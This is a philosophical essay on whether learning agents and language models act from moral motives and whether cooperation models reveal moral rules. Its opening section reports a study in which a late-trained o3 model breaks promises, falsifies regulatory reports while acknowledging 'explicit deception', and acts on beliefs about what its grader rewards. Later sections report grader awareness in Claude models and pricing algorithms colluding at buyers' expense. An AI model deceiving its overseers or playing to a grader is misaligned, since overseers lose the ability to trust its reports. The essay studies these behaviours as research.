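| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the models could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. In one transcript that the researchers picked as an illustration, the late model wrote "This is explicit deception" and then went ahead with the deception.

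The late model kept its promise 91% of the time, but apparently for much the same reason that the shopkeeper charges fair prices. The early model's behaviour depended far less on its beliefs about the grader, although the late model looks more honest from the right-hand column alone. The second premise can therefore be largely true of a model at one stage of training and largely false at another.

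These results come from a single training run, tested mostly on short coding tasks. They also do not refute Turner's narrower claim, because nobody offered the models reward without the task. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid being retrained, and the method does not distinguish these motives. The difference hardly matters for moral worth, since neither motive involves keeping a promise because one made it.

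### The fruit pickers

Changing an agent's beliefs about graders works only if it has such beliefs. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, proposed a test that could apply to both people and simple agents. Their example is a charity volunteer who may be trying to impress a date. How the volunteer responds if the date leaves, or if the shifts get longer, can help show why they came. Psychologists do much the same with animals when they raise the number of responses needed for each reward until the animal gives up.

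Even a sincere volunteer will stop at some point, and one who never stops may just be stubborn. Mao and colleagues therefore set two criteria for saying that one agent behaves more morally than another:

- it is less sensitive to cost when the behaviour is morally relevant;
- it still adjusts to cost when the behaviour is morally neutral.

The approach draws heavily on the work of Julia Haas, who co-wrote the study. In 2020 she proposed "moral gridworlds", small simulated environments in which agents learn to respond to moral considerations. In one of them, an agent would learn to balance profit against fairness in an ultimatum game, with human behaviour as the benchmark. Haas cautioned that a game can track fairness without explaining how it works.

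The new environment contains a tall agent and a short one, both of which live on fruit. The tall agent can pick from trees and shrubs and digest all fruit, but all fruit looks the same to it. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It cannot reach the trees, and only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs succeed. It also cannot tell trees from shrubs, so it sometimes tries to pick from trees.

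Mao and colleagues count an act of helping when the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks it and drops it, and the short agent eats it. The tall agent finds out from the failed attempt which fruit the short agent wants.

To make helping a greater sacrifice, the researchers moved the red fruit to the bottom of the map and the yellow fruit to the top, with a desert between them. The tall agent can eat well on either side but finds nothing to eat while crossing. In training, the desert's size was 0 or an odd number up to 15. In the tests, it was an even number from 0 to 20, so every desert the agents had to cross was a new size.

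The researchers trained three tall agents with Hughes and colleagues' guilt penalty, which compares the two agents' running totals. The penalty's weight, β, was 0.75 for agent A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. The short agents were purely selfish.

All three tall agents could help, but as the desert grew, A consistently helped more than B, and C stopped helping once helping became costly. By the first criterion, A behaved most morally and C least.

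The researchers did not test the second criterion, and they write that "we cannot conclude anything yet" about the agents' moral cognition. They doubt that the tall agents would behave differently if the short agent were absent, and carrying yellow fruit across the desert with nobody there to eat it would hardly count as kindness.

The test bears on the two senses of reward. Training had ended, so the agents could adapt to a wider desert only through their memory of the current episode. Mao and colleagues point out that these adjustments do not depend on a reward signal. Reward no longer reinforced agent A's trips, but the agent could still see both running totals and may have been acting to keep them close.

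The reward formula also suggests a less flattering explanation for the ranking. The running totals fade by 2.5% per step, so a fruit for the short agent narrows the gap by 1 at first and by smaller amounts later, which add up to 40. As long as the tall agent stays ahead, handing over one fruit can therefore save it up to 40β in penalties before discounting. That comes to 30 for A, 20 for B and 10 for C, compared with the 1 that any of them gets for eating a fruit. Training had simply made helping worth more to A. (Eating while ahead adds just as much to the penalties, so going without food in the desert may be less of a sacrifice than it looks.)

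### Language models when cooperation costs something

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested what language models do when the moral choice lowers their payoff. Their simulation, MoralSim, uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a pool that grows and is then split equally. Each game comes in a neutral version and with three stories that make cooperation the ethical choice:

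- two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully;
- two rival AI companies can gain users by training on data that violates people's privacy;
- two rival manufacturers can save money with a formula that harms the environment.

The models received no explicit goal. Their opponents either always cooperated or always defected, and in some runs a low payoff could end the game early. The table includes five of the nine models to show the range of results. Its last column scales each model's payoff from the worst (0%) to the best (100%) it could have received, given what its opponent did.

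| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral stories | Payoff, moral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 91.5% |

No model chose the moral action consistently. All nine cooperated less when their survival was at risk, and less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the 2026 promise test had a similar result. In that test, the late version of o3 broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before the researchers altered its beliefs.

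The increase in cooperation from the neutral version to the stories is more informative about motive than the scores themselves. The underlying game is the same, but GPT-4o's cooperation rose by 48 percentage points when there was a moral reason to cooperate. A model responding to that reason would behave roughly this way, but so would one that has learned to behave well when a prompt sounds like an ethics question.

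The scores are hard to interpret as a measure of morality because they count every refusal to cooperate as a lapse. If a business partner has lied about their earnings every month, I may be entitled to stop sharing mine. But a rival's pollution doesn't entitle me to pollute, because the people I would harm have done nothing wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices depended more on its opponent's conduct than on any other factor that Backmann and colleagues varied, and some of that dependence may have been fair reciprocity.

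Most of the models, however, cooperated most in the contract story, where only the partner would suffer, and least in the privacy story, where the victims were outside users. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treated partners better than competitors, but that is a poor reason to care less about the users.

### What a price cannot reveal

Tests of how much reward an agent will give up to help others measure the strength of its motive, but a designer can easily produce that strength. If helping gives the partner a reward of 2, an agent with an altruism weight of w will help as long as it gives up less than 2w. Raising w from 1 to 100 raises this limit from 2 to 200, which makes the agent look a hundred times as devoted. A large bonus for stacking boxes would make the agent give up just as much reward to stack them.

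The second criterion rules out agents that ignore all costs, but not agents with a large bonus for one kind of act. If the tall agent receives a reward of 50 for each act of helping and 1 for each fruit it eats, it will accept a cost of almost 50 to help and almost 1 to eat, so it passes both tests. It would also benefit when the short agent fails, since each failure is a chance to earn the bonus. If it could, it might move yellow fruit out of the short agent's reach to fetch it back.

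Helping less when it requires a greater sacrifice does not show a bad motive. A volunteer who stops coming when their child falls ill may have cared about the charity all along. Most moral views limit what we have to give up for others, and an agent that would cross any desert to deliver one fruit seems to give up too much for too little benefit.

Keeping the cost fixed and changing the reason for helping would be more revealing. The researchers could let the short agent eat its fill before the test, or give it a stomach that tolerates red fruit. If the tall agent still made the trip, it was probably not responding to the short agent's need. If it stopped making the trip, that would be some evidence that the need had moved it, and on Arpaly's view being moved by need is most of what moral worth requires. Højmark and colleagues' test follows the same logic by changing the grader's preferences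 and keeping the task the same.

No set of such tests can be complete. An agent that responds to need and one that responds to whatever its examiners take as a sign of need will behave alike until a test distinguishes them. Researchers can also look inside the network. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the model's reward in training and changed its behaviour, so the representation affected what the model did. But a model can represent the grader and care about other things too.

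Another option is to write the reasons into the agent. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a reason-based agent like the one in the bridge experiment, with a module that blocks any action the agent's ranked duties forbid. If this agent turns back for a drowning person, anyone can check that the danger of drowning was the reason, which a cost test could not establish. The paper claims only that the agent's actions are justified by the reasons it recognises. Whether the agent acts for those reasons, as Huck acts for Jim's sake, is a further question, since "drowning" in the module is a label that triggers a rule.

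### Judging people by what they do

A defender of these agents can reply, as with good will, that we cannot observe motives directly in people either. Kant thought we cannot be certain even of our own. If doubt about motives were enough to rule out moral worth, we could not credit anyone with it.

This reply is weakest for the simplest agents, because we can read everything they have learned. A Q-learner that remembers one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has a table of eight numbers, none of which represents the partner's welfare, a promise or a duty. The argument from motive seems to reach the right conclusion about such an agent for the wrong reason, because once learning has stopped, the agent doesn't act for the sake of reward or anything else.

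The reply is stronger for large networks, because nobody can easily tell how they work by inspecting them. But behaviour is weaker evidence of motive in these networks than in people. When a friend visits me in hospital, I judge their motive partly by what would have moved me to visit. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and their developers then train them to give responses that people approve of, so they would produce many of the usual signs of a good motive whether or not they had one.

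However, researchers can copy a model, change one belief in each copy and put both in the same situation, which nobody can do with a human volunteer. The gap of 78 percentage points between the two copies of the late o3 model is purely behavioural evidence, but from it we probably know more about why that model keeps its promises than we know about why most people keep theirs.

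## Moral standing and justification

An agent can act from the best of motives and still follow the wrong rules. The boldest claim that anyone makes for learning models is that they can reveal which rules are right. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Morality is the set of dispositions that sustain mutual benefit.
2. Learning models show which dispositions sustain mutual benefit.
3. So learning models show what morality requires.

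This needs much more support than a claim to explain cooperation or build cooperative machines. Philosophers have defended the first premise at length, and some computer scientists have come close to asserting the conclusion.

### The argument from mutual benefit

The first premise belongs to contractarianism, the view that moral rules get their authority from an agreement that would benefit everyone who makes it. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* is its most developed modern version. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, Gauthier wanted to show that even people who care only about themselves have reason to be moral. They can all gain from cooperating, but each can gain more by cheating. Rational people would therefore agree to limit how they pursue their own interests and become disposed to keep the agreement with others who do the same.

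To choose the terms, each party compares what it concedes with the most it could have gained. The best agreement keeps the largest of these relative concessions as small as possible. In the standard game, two agents that fail to agree get 2 each. If they can agree to toss a coin between outcomes, one agent can get at most 3.5 on average without leaving the other with less than 2. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 3, so each concedes 0.5 of a possible gain of 1.5, or one third. Any other agreement would require at least one of them to concede more.

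Keeping the agreement pays only if people can judge each other reasonably well. Suppose a share r of the population are what Gauthier calls constrained maximisers, who cooperate only with partners they take to be of the same kind. Two of them recognise each other with probability p, and a cheat fools one of them with probability q. Otherwise both sides defect. In the standard game, a constrained maximiser expects 2 + rp − (1 − r)q and a cheat expects 2 + 2rq, so the constrained maximiser does better if

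p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. Gauthier had no experiments to show that people are transparent enough for this, so he had to rely on argument. The second premise is appealing because learning models seem to offer something better than argument alone. A researcher can put agents together and see which dispositions they acquire and keep.

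Nallur and Collier (2019), in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, proposed a way for software agents to arrive at an ethics by agreement, but had no results to report. The agents would play a tournament of different games, recognise one another from game to game and bargain over rules of behaviour. The code that most agents still followed at the end would count as their society's ethics. Nallur and Collier foresaw that this code might be stable "but not palatable to human beings", and suggested ruling out unacceptable codes in advance. But that requires a standard of what is acceptable that doesn't come from the tournament.

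Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023), in *From computational ethics to morality*, go further, though they start from evolution instead of Gauthier's contract. They model a person as a reinforcement learner and treat a policy as a set of ethical guidelines of the form "in this situation, do that". The optimal policy is then what they call an objective ethics. Three theorems are supposed to show that it exists and that people can learn it:

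- with finitely many situations and actions and bounded rewards, some policy is optimal;
- Q-learning finds the value of every action if it tries each one in each situation endlessly often;
- the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to adjust a policy to improve it.

The theorems are sound, but they offer less than this. Nobody lives long enough to try every action in every moral situation even once. Improving a policy step by step can end at one that is better only than similar policies. The first two results also assume that nobody else is learning, a limit Garrido-Merchán points out in a later paper. Even if people could learn the optimal policy, it might not count as ethics.

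### A bystander who cannot act

Suppose A and B play the standard game, and cooperating also releases waste into a river. C lives downstream and loses 3 for each agent that cooperates. C has no actions to choose from.

| Outcome | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If A and B are patient and learn well, they will settle on mutual cooperation, which is the worst outcome for C and for the three of them together. Raising C's loss from 3 to 300, or turning it into a gain, would not change any number in A's and B's tables.

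If C gains the power to fine an agent 2 each time it cooperates, mutual cooperation brings A and B only 1 each, so they do better by defecting and the river stays clean. The waste is no more harmful to C than it was before. C's interests now affect the result only because C can fine A and B for ignoring them.

Contractarians face the same problem, because people have no reason to include in their agreement someone who has nothing to offer and cannot retaliate. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists severely disabled people, the global poor and animals among those the theory may exclude. Gauthier largely accepted that it excludes animals and people with the most severe disabilities.

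He did add a condition that nobody may enter the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off. This seems to protect C, but contractarians defend it on the ground that people will not keep an agreement that began in coercion, and A and B do not need C to keep any agreement. The condition also does not require anyone to help. If C were drowning in the river for some unrelated reason, A and B could walk past without making C worse off.

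Some philosophers think that contractarianism can include more people than this suggests. Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that many disabled people can contribute if others accommodate them, and that everyone else would gain from insurance against needing care. But people who already know they are healthy have less to gain from that insurance. Suppose care costs 20 a year, 5 people in 100 already need it, and each of the others has a 1% chance of needing it. Equal premiums would be 1.19 each, about six times the 0.2 that a healthy member can expect to claim. A cautious person might pay somewhat more than 0.2 for peace of mind, but perhaps not six times as much.

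Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers proposed that people who depend on others contribute by trusting them, since agreements are easier to enforce where trust is widespread. Trust is a real contribution, but basing a person's claim to care on it makes that claim depend on their temperament. Someone too frightened or too ill to trust a carer surely has no weaker a claim to care.

Animals cannot join the agreement, but someone who can may insist that it protect them. In an example from Andrew Cohen, Bob makes an agreement with Jane only if she recognises duties to his dog, Rosko. Similarly, B in the river case might care about C. If B's reward includes C's payoff at a weight of 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 3 = 0 to B and mutual defection is worth 2, so B will want the pollution to stop. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that contractarianism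 can give many animals enough standing to require decent treatment. But an arrangement like Bob's would not protect a stray that nobody loves, even though its pain is no less than Rosko's.

Future generations can neither help nor harm the people now alive. Gauthier's answer was that generations overlap, so each has younger people to bargain with, who will in turn bargain with those younger than themselves. This works for a fishery, where damage appears quickly, but works badly for a waste store that will leak in three hundred years, because the generations before then can all agree to leave it alone. Learning models usually leave this problem out. In Harvest, for example, the orchard resets at the start of each episode, so no agent inherits an orchard that earlier agents stripped.

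This theory also gives odd reasons when it reaches the right answer. Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people have in effect agreed among themselves to exploit everyone else. A contractarian can condemn that agreement as irrational, because it shut out people with whom cooperation would have been profitable. But the agreement would have been just as wrong if the victims had had nothing to trade.

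### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

C is an invented case, but economists have studied a similar one for years. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learners set prices for competing firms. In each period, each learner chose one of 15 prices after seeing both prices from the period before. Its reward was its own firm's profit, with a discount factor of 0.95. The learners could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to keep prices high.

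They did so anyway. Depending on the learning settings, their profits reached between 0.70 and 0.90 on a scale where 0 is the profit under competition and 1 is the profit if the firms acted as a single monopolist. The average was 0.85 in the case the researchers studied most closely, 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

To find out why neither firm undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to lower its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the firm that made it in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the profit score fell to 0.16.

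By the standards of most experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, this result is a success, because selfish agents learned to cooperate, punished defection and then forgave it. But the model includes buyers only as a formula that gives sales at each pair of prices. With the paper's settings, if both firms charge the same price, a score of 0.85 corresponds to a price of about 1.77, compared with 1.47 under competition. At the higher price, buyers lose about 1.35 in consumer surplus, the usual economic measure of what they gain from a market, for every 1 that the firms gain.

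Researchers disagree about how far this result applies to real markets. Under one typical setting, the learners needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change hourly. In *Artificial Collusion* (2026), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel object that Q-learners collude too slowly to matter to a firm. The rivals must also use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which suggests they would need an explicit agreement first. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel see no reason yet for regulators to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out an agreement or design them to collude.

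Newer algorithms weaken the objection about time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a method that learns about neighbouring prices at the same time instead of one table entry at a time. Its agents could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly changes, and in 36% of tests punishment made undercutting unprofitable. Frick also cites a 2023 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by almost a third after nearby rivals had both adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one had. Human sellers also collude, but Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, had people play the same market game as the algorithms and found that markets could become more collusive when algorithms took over.

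Some language models, however, keep prices high without punishing anyone. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a small model against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to charge high prices but never to retaliate. When trained against a rival that undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts. When each trained model played a copy of itself, both kinds could earn the same near-monopoly profits, but only the second could enforce them, and only in four of nine training runs. Buyers pay the same in both cases, but a regulator needs to know which kind of model it is dealing with.

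A contractarian can say that none of this refutes the first premise. Buyers can bargain and vote, so an agreement that included them would probably forbid price-fixing. That seems right, but the second premise still has a problem. The firms are the only players in the pricing model, so it shows only which dispositions benefit them. To learn which dispositions benefit everyone, a researcher would first have to decide who "everyone" is and include them in the model.

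### The judgement before learning

Whoever writes the reward makes that decision. In the river example, suppose that B's behaviour is fixed, whatever A does. If A cooperates, A loses 1, B gains 2 and C loses 3. The best policy for A then depends entirely on what its reward counts:

| A's reward | Change in A's reward if it cooperates | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| A's payoff | −1 | defect |
| A's and B's payoffs | +1 | cooperate |
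| All three payoffs | −2 | defect |
| C's losses | +3 | cooperate |

Each of these policies is optimal in the sense that Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho require, including the last, which belongs to an agent that exists to hurt C. The theorem holds for any bounded reward, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these policies to another. A policy can be objectively optimal for a given reward, but that does not show whether anyone should pursue that reward.

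Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho acknowledge that a reward covering only the individual gives ethical egoism and one covering all humanity gives utilitarianism. They explain moral disagreement as a difference in rewards, and they call the reward function the main point "where reflection is needed". But if two cultures can have different rewards, and therefore different optimal policies, the word "objective" adds little to "best by that culture's own standard".

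The suggestion that survival should be the reward still needs a justification. Natural selection may explain why people want to survive, but not why survival should be all that matters. Under this reward, a cruel policy and a kind one would both be optimal if they gave humanity the same chance of survival. If the cruel one gave a slightly better chance, only it would count as ethical.

Supporters of reward maximisation had suggested that a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would develop social intelligence, so that it could encourage children to make less mess. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) replies that it could also get rid of the children. Glukhov argues that someone has to tell the robot beforehand what it must not do, because it cannot safely learn a rule against killing by trial and error. This overstates how much a designer must specify in advance, since a robot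 could practise in simulation and learn from correction. But whoever builds the simulation or gives the correction still has to know that killing is wrong.

Moral consequences can also follow from choices that look purely technical. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) compared two kinds of pricing algorithm, one that learns only from the price it charged and one that also calculates what other prices would have earned. The two kinds produced markedly different prices. When the algorithms gave no weight to future profits, the second kind priced competitively, provided its calculations were perfect. An engineer choosing between them might not realise that the choice could affect how much buyers pay.

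### Owing someone an answer

Suppose C can speak and asks A why the pollution should continue. If A is a Q-learner, it has a table of expected rewards, which might explain its action but could not justify it to C. A also cannot assess whether its reward is the right one, because the learning rule takes each reward as given.

T. M. Scanlon thinks morality is about the possibility of such an answer. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. This view, contractualism, sounds like Gauthier's, but the parties are not bargaining for advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it rests on the equal moral status of persons. C therefore has a say even if C cannot fine anyone.

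Scanlon's view also differs from adding up payoffs. Suppose C loses only 1.5 in total from the waste when both agents cooperate. A and B each gain 1 over mutual defection, so the sum favours polluting the river. Scanlon instead compares objections one person at a time. If only these losses matter, C's objection to losing 1.5 is stronger than A's or B's objection to giving up 1. A designer could write this comparison into the reward, as they could the verdicts of most theories, and A would then leave the river clean, but without having answered C's objection.

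A term for C's loss, however heavily weighted, represents the loss but not C's authority to demand that A stop polluting. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall argues that a moral obligation gives C this authority, along with the authority to hold A to account if it doesn't stop. If A stops because C's loss makes the world worse, A is treating the loss as an unfortunate fact rather than responding to C's authority. C can often waive the demand, which would make the pollution permissible even though the loss was the same.

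Nicholas Southwood makes a similar objection to contractarianism itself. On this theory, he argues, if I break an agreement that it was in my interest to keep, I have reason to be angry with myself for acting irrationally, but not to feel guilty about the person I wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the bargain already takes other people's concerns into account, and that Gauthier describes how people who live by such rules could come to value them. A person might develop in that way, but the nearest thing to guilt in a Q-learner is the correction it makes when an outcome is worse than predicted, which concerns only its own reward.

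People may not be so different from reinforcement learning agents, since nobody chooses what they find rewarding. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho connect reward in humans with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and note that researchers have used this link to explain addiction. But addiction seems to me the best evidence against their view. An addict may know that what their brain rewards is not worth having, and can say so to the people their addiction has hurt.

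A language model can also discuss whether its reward is a good one, so this objection is weaker against it than against a Q-learner. But to be answerable to someone, a model must give justifications that have some connection with what it goes on to do. Tran and Yu found that most of the agents that wrote about price wars never engaged in one.

### Wider rewards, learned rewards and votes

The obvious reply is to add C's payoff, with a weight of v, to the rewards of both A and B. Each then gets 3 − 6v from mutual cooperation and 2 from mutual defection, so when v exceeds 1/6, both do better by defecting, which leaves the river clean. This protects animals and future people in a way that a bargain cannot, because C need not be able to retaliate, speak or even know that A and B exist. It may be enough for an engineer's purposes.

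The argument from mutual benefit still fails when C is included, because A and B gain nothing by caring about C. The designer included C after judging that C matters, so the model cannot be evidence for that judgement. The designer also has to choose v. When v is 0.1, the pollution continues, and nothing in the learning process indicates that 0.1 is too low. If C is a salmon, somebody has to decide what number represents its loss. If C stands for future people, A's policy may affect how many of them there are, and a reward that adds up their welfare can favour a different policy from one that averages it.

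Designers could avoid imposing their own views by learning the reward from people, for instance by asking them to compare pairs of outcomes and training a model to predict their answers. The learned reward can include considerations that a designer would have missed, but it also omits whatever those people overlook. A reward learned only from A's and B's choices would give C no weight. The designer still decides whom to ask and how to combine their answers, and cannot ask animals or people who have not yet been born.

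A vote combines people's views more openly. But if A, B and C vote on whether the pollution may continue, A and B will outvote C, even though C loses three times as much as they gain together. The designer can add rights that no majority may override, but would then need a reason for those rights other than the vote. Still, unlike a reward written in private, a vote gives C a chance to object before A and B start learning, and gives A and B a procedure they can point to when C complains. This partly meets what Scanlon and Darwall ask for, though only for those who can take part.

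### Testing whether a moral idea can work

A more modest reply is only that models test whether a moral idea is feasible, not that they reveal what is right. People cannot have a duty to do what is impossible, so it would count against a proposed rule if no group of agents could keep it. This is the most defensible use of the models in moral argument. For example, anyone who recommends unconditional kindness should know what happens to a kind agent among selfish ones.

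An agent's failure to follow a rule in a model is hard to interpret. Q-learning may be a poor way to learn the rule, in which case people might manage better. More importantly, an agent that abandons a rule usually could have kept it, but its reward favoured something else. If two agents can leave a river clean but will do so only when a third can fine them, their unwillingness does not excuse the pollution. This kind of feasibility test measures how much a rule requires of selfish agents, whereas most moral views expect people to be somewhat less selfish.

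Becker's insurance scheme would make a good test. A researcher could give learning agents different risks of needing care, let them join or leave each year, and recalculate the premium from whoever remained. If healthy agents left, the premium would rise for the others, more would leave, and the scheme might collapse. The model could show how cautious the agents would have to be to prevent this, or whether only compulsory membership would prevent it, but not whether the healthy members who left had wronged those who stayed.
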